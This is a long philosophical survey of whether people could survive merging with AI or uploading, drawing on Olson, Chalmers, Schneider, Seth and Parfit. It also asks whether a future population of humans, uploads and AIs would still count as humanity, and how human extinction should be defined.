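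Gradual replacement is harder for Olson to rule out, because Dave keeps 99 percent of his brain from one month to the next. Olson doubts that anyone believes a person could survive gradual uploading but not sudden uploading. Chalmers comes close to this view, since he is fairly confident that a person would survive the gradual procedure but unsure about the sudden one. Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about both and think both face the same difficulties.

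Olson does not discuss implants, but his view fairly clearly implies that an animal with electrodes in its motor cortex is still the same animal, just as one with a pacemaker is. On this view, Noland Arbaugh's implant does not put him in danger of ceasing to exist. Even an exocortex would not end a person if it left the organism alive. The person would still be the animal, even if most of the thinking took place on a distant server.

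This makes the biological account the most reassuring one for people who only add parts. But the reassurance applies only to the animal, which would survive even if the device had replaced all its opinions. The danger lies in discarding the body. If Ruth's exocortex kept running after her body died, with all her memories and plans, Olson would have to say that Ruth had died and that something else was carrying on her work.

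### Why digital parts might not be conscious

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory signals and correct the predictions that fail. Some predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to control it. The brain treats the predicted state as a target and acts to bring it about. Seth suggests that emotions, which always feel more or less good or bad, are linked to this regulation, and that brains may have begun predicting because doing so kept bodies alive.

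Even a single living cell keeps rebuilding its own material and boundary, whereas a computer takes in data and produces something other than itself. Seth infers that a brain has no clean division between hardware and software, so there may be no program for an engineer to copy. He presents this as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but says it does not disprove the idea.

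None of this requires carbon to have a special power. Seth accepts that life could have a different chemistry, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests that defenders of the biological view may simply regard carbon as the better building material. It notes that carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and burns to a gas. A silicon-based organism that breathed oxygen would instead produce solid silica, the main component of sand.

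Seth's main reply to the replacement argument is that it may be impossible to build chips that perfectly imitate neurons. He takes one example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that evolution has made the brain's functions hard to separate from its chemistry. The brain uses nitric oxide as a signal, and because it passes freely through cell membranes, the chips would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the neuron that fires them by preventing a buildup of damaging oxygen compounds. If real chips changed how the brain worked, its behavior would change too, and nobody would have to explain how experience could fade while everything else stayed the same.

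Seth adds that even with perfect chips, someone's experience could change without their experiencing the change. This is close to Block's complaint that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The practical objection is more damaging, because it applies to anything surgeons might really implant. But it doesn't show that the details a chip would miss are the ones that produce experience.

Seth thinks a simulated brain may have no experience, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about the rain but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, and he thinks consciousness is one of them.

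In a 2014 reply to Chalmers, Massimo Pigliucci doubts both that uploads would be conscious and that anyone would survive becoming one. According to a review published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, he directs two of his four objections about consciousness at the theory that the mind is computation and two at functionalism in general. This distinction matters for merger because, if consciousness depends on organization but not on computation, suitable artificial parts inside the skull might preserve it, while a program on an ordinary computer could not. The reviewer found merit in some of Pigliucci's arguments but thought others failed to engage with what Chalmers had said.

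### Schneider's advice to customers

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, illustrate these worries with a customer's choice at the Center for Mind Design, an imaginary shop that sells brain enhancements in 2045. Human Calculator gives customers the mathematical abilities of a savant, and Zen Garden the meditative states of a Zen master. A rumored bundle called Merge would gradually enhance all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud over five years.

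Whether the customer would survive depends on what a person is. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, Merge kills them. If they are souls, survival depends on whether the soul would stay with the altered brain. On the psychological account, a person can survive a change of material but perhaps not a drastic change of memory or personality, so even Zen Garden could be dangerous. Someone who believes that the self is an illusion has no survival to protect and can decide on other grounds, such as the happiness of future beings.

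Schneider is a transhumanist, someone who favors using technology to extend human life and abilities, but she thinks uploading would fail. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that it would at best create a doppelgänger while the original died on the scanning table. She also sees a risk, which she calls "brain drain", in replacing brain tissue with chips. If the self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of it would be fatal. Futurism reported her warning in the *Financial Times* that Musk's plan could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

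She would accept slow biological enhancements, which don't damage the brain or suddenly change a person's abilities. Devices outside the head are also fairly safe, and some might even help a person persist. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which are records from devices such as a neck-worn camera that takes pictures through the day. On the psychological account, a lifelog could strengthen someone's links to their past by recovering memories they would have lost. But some philosophers think that a person also has to make sense of their life as a story, and software that arranged the pictures into a story might weaken that process.

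Chips fall in between. Schneider would be very careful about adding even one, and the danger would depend on where it went and what it replaced. Replacing tissue responsible for consciousness with a chip would be much riskier than implanting electrodes that record from the motor cortex and replace nothing.

Schneider expects the question about consciousness to be easier to answer than the one about identity. Her "chip test" would study patients who have artificial parts in place of brain tissue. If an aspect of their experience disappeared, they could report the loss, and researchers would learn that this kind of chip was made of the wrong material. No similar test could show whether the patient was still the same person, because a duplicate would have the same memories and would sincerely claim to be the original.

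Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". Philosophers have disagreed about identity for centuries, so customers should not stake their lives on one theory. Regulators should require sellers to disclose the controversy, and counselors could explain it, much as they help patients decide about genetic testing.

A cautious person can choose biological enhancement over merging with AI without knowing which theory of personal identity is right. Slowly improving a healthy brain by biological means should preserve the person if people are animals, if they are brains, and probably if they are chains of memory and character. Merging preserves the person only if particular disputed theories are true.

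Schneider told Horgan that she might still try some chips if she had a month to live because of a brain tumor, and hope that brain drain did not set in. After hundreds of years of being herself, she might also choose a change she knew could end her existence. She worries that people will feel pressure to get implants in order to compete, and her caution would be harder to follow if employers came to expect them.

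### The best replies

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer to the BioDave argument is to treat the scan as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies and both keep working. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is. But it also seems wrong to say that the original has died. Derek Parfit held that the relation that matters in survival holds between the original and each of the resulting people. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

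This view accepts that DigiDave is not Dave but denies that a destructive scan would be as bad as death. But if Dave survives equally as both, it is no longer clear why BioDave should keep the house. The two cases are also not quite alike, because each body in the surgical case receives half of the original brain, while BioDave keeps all of it.

Olson thinks the best reply to the view that people are animals may be that objects have parts in time as well as in space. A person's adolescence would be a part of them, just as their nose is. BioDave and DigiDave would then have been two people all along, who shared their early years as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. A single material thing could consist of Dave's body up to the scan and a computer afterward, even though no matter passed between them.

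There would be too many such objects for all of them to be people. For example, one object would consist of Olson until midnight and a reader of his after that, and nobody would call that a person. Olson suggests that the stages of a person must be connected by self-interest. He imagines kidnappers who will scan him, then torture either the human being or the emulation, and who let him choose which. Even if he were entirely selfish, he would much prefer them to torture the emulation, so he concludes that scanning does not preserve what matters to him.

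An optimist can object that Olson still has a human body to worry about in this story, and that he might feel differently if only the emulation were left. Olson answers that what a person has reason to care about would then depend on whether someone else existed, a view that no philosopher he knows of accepts. But he admits that he isn't very confident, and that his reactions to the imagined cases may be mistaken.

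Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) reply to the biological view of consciousness in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* by asking whether biology matters for what it is made of or for what it does. Suppose the material itself matters, and surgeons replace a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in the same way. As in Chalmers's thought experiment, the patient would behave exactly as before, so no evidence could show that experience had gone. A similar doubt would already apply to a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through implanted electrodes. Anyone who thinks the material is decisive would have to wonder whether the patient saw anything.

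Bekkers and Ciaunica defend the biological view in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They hold that experience is fundamental and that a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. They accept that data alone can't decide between such worldviews, and they argue for theirs on grounds of coherence and simplicity.

If biology matters because it can process information in ways that nothing else can, the claim is testable. It is also compatible with functionalism, since perhaps only living things can carry out the functions that count. Klatzmann and Doerig say its defenders must show both that some ability is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. They don't think anyone has yet shown both for the same ability. Digital models of the weather soon diverge from the real weather, but they still reproduce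 a hurricane's size, speed and eye. A digital brain might likewise miss many details and still capture what matters.

Other philosophers have made the same point. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, argues that if frogs are conscious because of what their biology lets them do, it must be true that ordinary computers could never match a frog's behavior and general abilities. They can't yet, but he thinks the trend suggests they might.

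If biology matters because of what it does, a bad chip would change what the patient said and did, so Schneider's test could detect the failure and the surgeons could stop. If the material itself matters, a chip that worked perfectly could end the patient's experience without any warning. Klatzmann and Doerig regard that possibility as useless to science but concede that it could be true.

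## The case that survival is not what matters

In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit argued that survival matters to people because certain psychological relations normally come with it, and that those relations can hold even when the person does not survive. He rejected an assumption that optimists and pessimists usually share when they argue over whether a person would survive merger, which is that someone facing the scanner should care about survival most. If he was right, Ruth could accept that the emulation is someone else and still have little to fear from the scan.

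### One person continuing as two

Chalmers's reply about fission comes from Parfit's main argument, which develops a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in three stages:

1. Surgeons move a patient's whole brain into a body just like her old one. Most people would say that she survives, since whoever wakes up has her brain, her memories and her character.
2. People have survived strokes and injuries that destroyed half of the brain. So if the surgeons moved only one half and destroyed the other, she would survive that too.
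3. The surgeons move both halves, each into its own body. Two people wake up, and each is related to the patient exactly as the single survivor was in the second case.

Parfit assumes that either half of the brain could support an ordinary mental life, which he thinks may be true of some people. The patient can't be both of the people who wake up, and picking one would be arbitrary. If she is neither, she no longer exists. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure, since either operation alone would have saved her.

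Parfit rejects one possible solution, that the patient is a single person with two bodies and a divided mind, though he does not find it absurd. He imagines a student near the end of a maths exam who can disconnect the halves of his brain at will, try a different method with each, and then reunite them to write up the better answer. But the patient's two successors could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognize each other if they met. Parfit thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

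He concludes that the patient is neither of them and has lost nothing that matters. Regarding division as death would be like regarding taking a drug that doubles your lifespan as death. The only difference is that the patient's extra years run side by side. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit adds a comparison with a community where every child has a twin, and where children without a sibling suffer psychological harm. One year some mothers have triplets. Those children have no twin, but only because they each have two siblings, so their parents have no reason to grieve.

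Parfit's reply to critics, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, allowed that multiplying might not be quite as good as ordinary survival. Being married twice might not be quite as good as being married once, he wrote, but it would be absurd to say that it amounts to staying single. Two successors with a claim to one house and one spouse would have problems, but they would still be alive.

The argument from division does not yet show that uploading preserves what matters, because each successor has half of the original brain and an emulation has none of it. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the cause of psychological continuity is unimportant. Suppose artificial eyes gave a blind woman visual experiences that depended reliably on what was in front of her. Even if this did not count as real seeing, it would be just as good. Parfit says the same of memories and intentions that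 reach a new body through a machine.

Parfit applies this to a case in which a teletransporter builds a replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The replica promises to love his wife, raise his children and finish his book. Parfit admits that this would console him only a little, but argues that he should regard it as about as good as ordinary survival. The comparison with eyes is weakest here. People value sight mainly for what it lets them do and enjoy, and the replica's sight would be no use to the man on Earth. Anyone who shares Olson's reaction to the kidnappers, and would rather the emulation were tortured, will say that survival is not like sight.

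### Identity and the facts beneath it

Parfit has another argument that involves no branching. As a reductionist about persons, he thinks a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or further fact. If he is right, a change of identity always consists in some other change, and we can ask whether that other change matters in itself.

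Parfit imagines a partly paralyzed man whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his twin's body. Someone who thinks that a person is a body would have to say that the paralyzed man dies and his twin wakes up, mistaken about who he is. But Parfit says this "death" would only mean that the brain gets its blood from a different heart and controls different limbs. Nobody would refuse a cure for paralysis for those reasons alone.

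The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that small facts can matter because of what they add up to. Parfit answers with the example of a patient whose heart is still beating but who will never regain consciousness. He says that, by Johnston's reasoning, the heartbeat would be worth preserving because it makes it correct to call the patient alive, even if it is worth nothing in itself. The example will not persuade everyone, since many people believe such a life is worth preserving.

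Johnston also objects that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters, if everything consists in facts about particles and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit replies that he means a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knew everything about a patient's brain and mind, and who understood the word "person", could work out any remaining facts about identity, but nobody could work out the important facts about a patient's life just from knowing English and how the particles move.

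This second argument works only if reductionism is true. If a soul left the man's head during the operation, much more than his blood supply would have changed. Parfit thinks that souls could have existed but that there is no good evidence for them.

### How a lineage loses touch with its beginning

If what matters is psychological, it comes in degrees. Parfit argues for this partly from fusion, in which two people become one, and partly from imaginary beings who are like humans except that they reproduce by dividing. In his example, a being called A divides into B+1 and B+2. B+2 divides in turn, and after four divisions one descendant is B+30.

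A is related to B+2 as a person today is related to the same person tomorrow. B+2 seems to remember A's life from the inside and can carry out A's plans. But memories fade, fulfilled ambitions give way to new ones, and character gradually shifts. B+30 may have no direct link to A, and so no connectedness with A. B+30 is still continuous with A, because continuity requires only a chain of overlapping links, and B+30 is linked to B+14, B+14 to B+6, B+6 to B+2, and B+2 to A.

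Parfit proposes a separate term for each relation. A **descendant self** of A is any later individual who is psychologically continuous with A, however remote. A **future self** of A is a descendant self who also has direct links to A, and being a future self is a matter of degree. B+30 is a descendant self of A but may not be a future self at all.

The distinction also applies when no one divides. Parfit imagines beings whose bodies last forever but whose minds keep changing, so that direct psychological links last only for a limited time. These beings could call themselves immortal, since each has an unbroken history. But if one said "I once lived by the sea", its listeners could not assume that it remembered the place or had anything in common with whoever lived there. Parfit thinks they would do better to speak of a series of selves. An upload on well-maintained hardware could be in the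 same position.

An augmented person could get there much sooner. Suppose a teacher named Nora has ten augmentations. Each one preserves 80 percent of the memories, plans and traits she had just before it, and old and new ones are lost at the same rate. After *n* augmentations, a fraction 0.8^*n* of her original memories, plans and traits remains.

| Augmentations | Links kept from the step before | Links kept from the original Nora |
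|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 80% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |

Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. If we treat half of Nora's original links as a rough equivalent, she stops being strongly connected to her starting point at the fourth augmentation. But each step is strongly connected to the one before, so continuity never breaks. In a more extreme case, each augmentation would remove a different tenth of the original links, and none would be left after the last one.

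Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives being enhanced one component at a time, as long as each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Suppose Nora has ten such augmentations. Parfit could agree that she survives them all and still deny that she has much reason to look forward to the tenth. Limiting the change at each step preserves her identity, but the small changes could still add up until she has little psychological connection to the person at the end. To preserve that connection, her surgeons would have to compare each version of her with the original.

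This would affect how Nora should plan. Parfit argues that it can't be irrational to care less about one's distant future if the reason is weaker connection rather than the mere passage of time. He adds in a note that doing so may be morally questionable, since later selves have no say. If so, when Nora agrees to something irreversible that will mostly affect the tenth version of her, she is partly deciding for someone else.

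Ordinary life weakens connections too, and Parfit says he has few memories of what he experienced twenty years earlier. In 1971 he wrote that connectedness clearly seemed the more important relation for his dividing beings, but admitted he would need more argument to show the same for humans. Someone who thinks an unbroken chain of connections is enough can regard the tenth Nora much as most people regard themselves in old age.

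### Weir's dilemma

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) uses Parfit's ideas to criticize the people most eager to merge, arguing that the usual case for becoming posthuman relies on two incompatible views of what a person is.

Transhumanists argue for becoming posthuman by promising the reader an escape from death and a far better life. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is signed "Your Possible Future Self". Weir says such promises make sense only if identity is a deep further fact, because otherwise one's own survival would not matter as much as transhumanists think. But when transhumanists explain how a person could become posthuman, they say, as Kurzweil does, that a person is a pattern, which requires identity to be reducible to patterns.

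Weir uses two cases to show why reductionism undermines the promise. In the first, a clinic replaces half of a customer's brain with more powerful silicon circuits. If identity is reducible, there may be no fact about whether the person who wakes up is her or someone else, though she naturally assumes there is. Once everyone knows how much of her psychology and brain has continued, all that remains is to decide how much is enough to count as the same person, much as historians might decide whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest. The decision would be partly arbitrary, and it is hard to believe that anything as important as life or death depends on it.

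The other case is a double upload. If technicians transfer the customer's psychological states to one computer, reductionists of the relevant kind say she survives. If they also transfer them to a second computer, she is neither upload, just as Parfit's patient is neither of her successors. Someone who thought identity mattered should welcome the single upload and dread the double one, even though the second transfer removes nothing from the first computer.

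Transhumanists who hold that identity is reducible to physical and psychological facts have to explain why anyone should value it so highly, while those who hold that it is a further fact beyond these have to explain why it would be preserved when a person is transferred to a machine.

### Replies that try to keep survival important

Some philosophers accept that identity is reducible but deny that this makes it less valuable. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for six-sided solids with square faces. On learning that cubes are such solids, this person should start valuing the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that identity is non-branching psychological continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir prefers a comparison with someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns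 that it is ordinary violet quartz. This person would be right to value it less.

Which comparison fits depends on why people want to survive. If they want to because they believe in something like a soul, survival is like the amethyst. But in the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, only 12 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward a further-fact view of identity, while 34 percent favored a psychological one. Those who didn't favor the further-fact view presumably still wanted to survive. Parfit's explanation is that many people reject souls on reflection but still feel as if they had one. If he is right, it is hard to tell which belief a person's wish to survive depends on.

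Johnston is more moderate. He thinks that identity normally matters but that, in a bizarre case such as the double upload, it would be reasonable for the customer to care about both uploads as she cares about herself, though neither would be her. Weir answers that transhumanists are proposing exactly these bizarre cases. An adviser who says that ceasing to exist is no great drawback can't also sell the procedure as a way to go on existing. This is a fair criticism of the sales pitch, but if Johnston is right about what the customer can reasonably care about, the procedure still gives her most of what she wanted, even if it doesn't count as survival.

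David Lewis tried to avoid the choice by arguing that people have parts in time, a view Olson illustrated by comparing people to railway lines. On this view, two people exist before the double upload and both survive it. In Parfit's objection, which Weir adapts, somebody destroys the second computer soon afterward, so one of the two people dies young. The person who lives on is psychologically continuous with the one who died, but is a different person.

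Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that before the split the two people share every thought, so neither can wish for their own survival in particular. Their wish has to be plural, either a weak wish that at least one of them survives or a strong wish that both do. To test which wish someone has, he uses a kind of life insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company periodically records a customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this has mainly the weak wish.

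Lewis concedes that such plural wishes are not quite common sense. Weir takes this as an admission that Lewis's theory can't justify the ordinary desire that *I* survive, and he seems to be right. Weir also points out that Lewis has to choose a more or less arbitrary degree of connection at which one person ends and another begins. But the weak wish is close to what Parfit recommends, and it would make a backup worth having.

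Transhumanists could instead accept that identity is a further fact and rely on Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement, which does not assume any particular theory of identity. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100 percent. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would keep the brain working, but that helps only if preserving the brain's functions also preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. The appeal to a single stream of consciousness has the same problem. Experience might continue throughout the operation but belong to the original person at the start and to someone else by the end.

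Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will find out which procedures people survive, but Weir doubts it. If identity is independent of every physical and psychological fact, more computing power won't help without new data about the movements of souls. He therefore advises people who believe identity is such a further fact to keep their enhancements as moderate as possible. But this advice assumes that souls tend to stay with brains that change only a little, and believers have no more data about that than about uploading.

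### Whether modest concern is enough

A transhumanist could also accept Parfit's conclusion and stop promising survival. Bostrom once suggested that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves survived and flourished, even if they no longer counted as the same person. Weir thinks this position is coherent but much less attractive. Its supporters would have to stop calling death a great tragedy, since Parfit says his death "seems to disappear" when he redescribes it as an end to certain causal connections. Many people would also have little interest in future beings who had their memories but were not them. Weir says he would prefer to live on by having children and writing philosophy.

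A follower of Parfit can answer that Weir is comparing uploading with a deeper kind of survival, which nobody has if reductionism is true. In that case, a person's relation to an accurate upload may be much the same as their relation to themselves next year. A dying person can then ask whether they want someone to exist who remembers their life, loves the same people and carries on their work. Even modest concern for that future person is a reason to say yes, and uploading doesn't have to compete with having children.

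Parfit distinguishes several kinds of concern people have for their own future. They want their ambitions fulfilled, and they care about their future selves somewhat as they care about relatives and friends. Both kinds of concern could extend to an upload or a descendant self. Another kind is anticipation, the special way people dread their own pain and look forward to their own pleasure. Parfit thinks reductionism leaves no ground for it. Bostrom's letter from a blissful future appeals mostly to anticipation, whereas someone who uploads for Parfit's reasons would be acting more like a person who leaves money to a favorite niece.

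Weir's last objection is that anyone who values psychological links should prefer changes that preserve as many as possible, which would rule out the radical transformations that transhumanists want. This is sensible advice for Nora up to a point, but Parfit does not say that only these links matter. He would accept a new body because being cured of paralysis heavily outweighs any regret about the old one. Nora could likewise give up some of her connection to the future in exchange for a much better life for whoever lives it. How much to give up is a matter of judgment, and Parfit offers no formula.

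Reductionism also affects how people should feel about each other. Weir points out that most people want their friends themselves to be happy, not just somebody with their friends' characteristics. On Parfit's view, Ruth's brother should not mind whether the emulation that comes to make peace with him is really Ruth, if it is fully continuous with her. Parfit saw the difficulty, and ended his 1971 paper by asking whether people could weaken their egoism and their fear of distant death without also weakening their love for particular people. He thought some of the love would probably go too, and could only hope that the bad emotions depended more on false beliefs than the good ones did.

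## Whether a mixed population would still be humanity

Parfit often compared people to nations. A nation consists of citizens who live together in certain ways on some territory, and few people think it also has a soul. If some of these things continue and others stop, there may be no definite answer to whether it is still the same nation. Most people can accept this about England after 1066. Humanity could also continue in some respects and stop in others, but it is harder to accept that there might be no answer to whether it had survived.

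### Four kinds of continuity

A future population could be continuous with the present one through biological descent, remembered history, institutions or values. These have mostly gone together, because people learn their history and values from other humans, who also run their institutions. A mixed population could separate them. Suppose there are 10 billion minds at each of three stages:

| Stage | Unmodified humans | Augmented humans | Uploads | AIs |
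|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Late | 3% | 7% | 30% | 60% |

If biological descent is what counts, the species survives throughout. The late stage still has 300 million unmodified humans, roughly as many people as lived on Earth a thousand years ago, and another 700 million who are augmented but still human organisms. But human organisms fall from 99 percent of the population to 70 percent and then 10, so most of the late-stage population doesn't belong to the species. Someone might stretch descent to cover uploads, since each came from a particular person, which would raise the shares to 99.5, 85 and 40 percent.

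These percentages would fall just as far if the number of humans stayed the same and the rest of the population grew enough. Ten billion unmodified humans would be 3 percent of a population of about 330 billion. The percentages also depend on how one counts copies. If the 6 billion AIs in the late stage were all copies of one system and counted as a single mind, the share of unmodified humans would rise from 3 to 7.5 percent.

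Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick that shows why remembered history matters. Humans go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch and never learns that there were earlier ones. Frick says the species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" is lost. The three stages above avoid this loss if the uploads keep their memories and the AIs learn human history.

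AIs would learn human history from others, as children learn nearly all of theirs, and nobody alive remembers the eighteenth century. One could object that the history still wouldn't belong to AIs, any more than Rome's history belongs to a scholar who studies it. As with immigrants, that may depend partly on whether the newcomers come to regard the past as theirs and partly on whether everyone else agrees.

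The table is a poor guide to what would happen to institutions. A few thousand Normans took over most of England's great estates and high offices while the rest of the population stayed much the same. AIs that made up half a percent of the early population could likewise control its courts, banks and armies. A parliament, however, could last into the late stage if it admitted augmented people, uploads and AIs under rules that the existing members had accepted. It would have much the same claim to continuity as parliaments that gave the vote to workers and women. But if everyone had one vote, human organisms would by then have only 10 percent of the votes, and uploads could gain more by copying themselves.

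The percentages needn't determine what a population values either. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Everybody would still be *Homo sapiens*, but science, art and complex language would end. A population could therefore be entirely human by descent and have lost most of what people value about humanity. The late population could have kept most of it if the uploads and AIs cared about the same things as people do now.

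In the early stage, humanity continues by every criterion unless a few AIs have seized power or people's values have collapsed. By the late stage, it could easily continue by some criteria and not by others. If Parfit's approach is right, someone who knew who was descended from whom, who governed, and what the population remembered and cared about would know everything there was to know about whether humanity had survived. They could still choose which of these facts should determine what counts as "humanity", but they couldn't discover that one choice was correct.

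### What would count as extinction

How we define humanity matters in practice because people trying to prevent human extinction may mean different things by it. Torres (2025) says in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take it to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists also count any successors as human, including nonbiological ones, though some require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains the terms.

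Finneron-Burns compares several definitions of humanity. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents (beings that can respond to moral reasons) that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns requires "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

| Definition of humanity | Everyone uploads | Only newly built AIs remain | A few people survive in misery |
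|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| Intelligent life from Earth | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Humans and any moral agents they give rise to | Not extinct if the uploads are moral agents | Not extinct if the AIs are moral agents | Not extinct |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

Finneron-Burns's definition helps explain why a few miserable survivors would be little comfort. But it also means that humanity could go extinct and then return when conditions improved, which is not how people normally use the word "extinct". Bostrom deals with the same case more simply by calling it an existential catastrophe, a category that includes both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

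Bostrom's own definition has the opposite problem, because it counts any intelligent life from Earth as humanity. If "life" can include machines, an AI that killed everyone would count, so humanity would not be extinct. Bostrom could still call the killing an existential catastrophe if the AI had no worthwhile future, but it is strange to describe that AI as a surviving part of humanity.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, sees this as a general challenge for people who worry about AI. They need an idea of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous machines. Sauchelli proposes starting from what people are. If "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, a theory of what you and I are should determine who can go extinct.

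If people are organisms, as Olson thinks, then no nonbiological AI could be one of us, and a future in which only such AIs survived would be our extinction. Sauchelli considers widening the view to include organisms suitably related to *Homo sapiens*. It would be odd, for example, to call it extinction if severe environmental damage led our descendants to evolve into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and enjoyed our art.

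But another of Sauchelli's cases poses a problem for the wider view. The environment deteriorates so badly that people survive only by replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts, and later they may return to biological bodies. The wider view implies that they went extinct in between, because the organisms did not persist. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. He also points out that transhumanists can't consistently both expect to survive as uploads and define extinction as the end of all such organisms.

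If people are minds, the answer depends on what minds require. On some versions of the psychological account, the necessary mental states need living tissue, so an AI could be one of us only if it had the right biology, which the systems in this debate are not expected to have. But if functionalism is true, AIs that were conscious and had the right continuity of mental states could count as some of us, however much more intelligent they were. Sauchelli imagines such AIs trying to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failing. Billions of people might have died, but humanity would not be extinct.

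The psychological account also implies that humanity could go extinct in new ways. If a person's survival requires continuity of memory, an event that broke that continuity in everyone at once could end humanity even if every body stayed alive.

Sauchelli's argument shows that an AI might be the same kind of thing as a person, but that is not enough to make its survival ours. People on a distant planet with minds like ours would also be the same kind of thing as us, but if humanity went extinct, their doing well would not mean that we had survived. The survivors must also be connected to us, as future humans are by ancestry and upbringing. An AI would need a similar connection, such as having learned from people or taken over their projects, so the four continuities become relevant again.

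Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems could be some of us, because he isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have the relevant kind of consciousness. He adds that AIs might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do. A mixed population could therefore owe moral consideration to all its members without agreeing on which of them were human.

How much the definition matters depends on what makes extinction bad. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. According to Torres, most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would eliminate all future people. If a plague in the late stage killed every human organism but spared the uploads and AIs, it would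 be Parfit's worst case unless the survivors count as humanity, in which case 10 percent of humanity would have died and the rest would still have a future.

### The case for successors

Those who hold the successor view think it would be enough for what is valuable to continue, even if no human organisms remained. The best-known picture of such a future comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. He predicts a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken over (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*).

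Moravec argues that humans evolved from organisms that passed on almost everything through genes, but now also rely on a growing body of culture stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still depends on biological people. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will be able to pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and Moravec says our DNA will then no longer have a role.

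Moravec didn't think this had to leave human minds behind. Blumberg, in *Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, quotes a passage from Moravec's book in which he asks whether human minds will also be "lost in the coup" and answers "Perhaps not". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, Moravec said that people could change themselves and could also build "robot children" suited to modern conditions. He saw merger and succession as two ways of carrying on the same inheritance.

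Uploading a mind is different from having a child, because at best it preserves someone who already exists, and otherwise it makes a copy of them. Some people in Silicon Valley now talk as if the two were the same. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner at which the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead.

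Moravec (1999) says in *Robot* that we can view intelligent machines as "children of our minds" because they will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. The comparison would be much weaker for a machine that shared none of our goals or values. People do love children who reject their values, but usually because they raised those children, and few people will have raised an AI.

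The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs will be humanity's literal descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behavior. He says most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs will tend to pass these on when they help build better AIs. Hanson calls hostility to AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake" because natural selection generally favors instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones.

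He compares people who want to stop AI with people who want to stop anyone from leaving Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He says that before there are any settlers, nobody has a general evolutionary reason to favor one kind of descendant over another. He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's.

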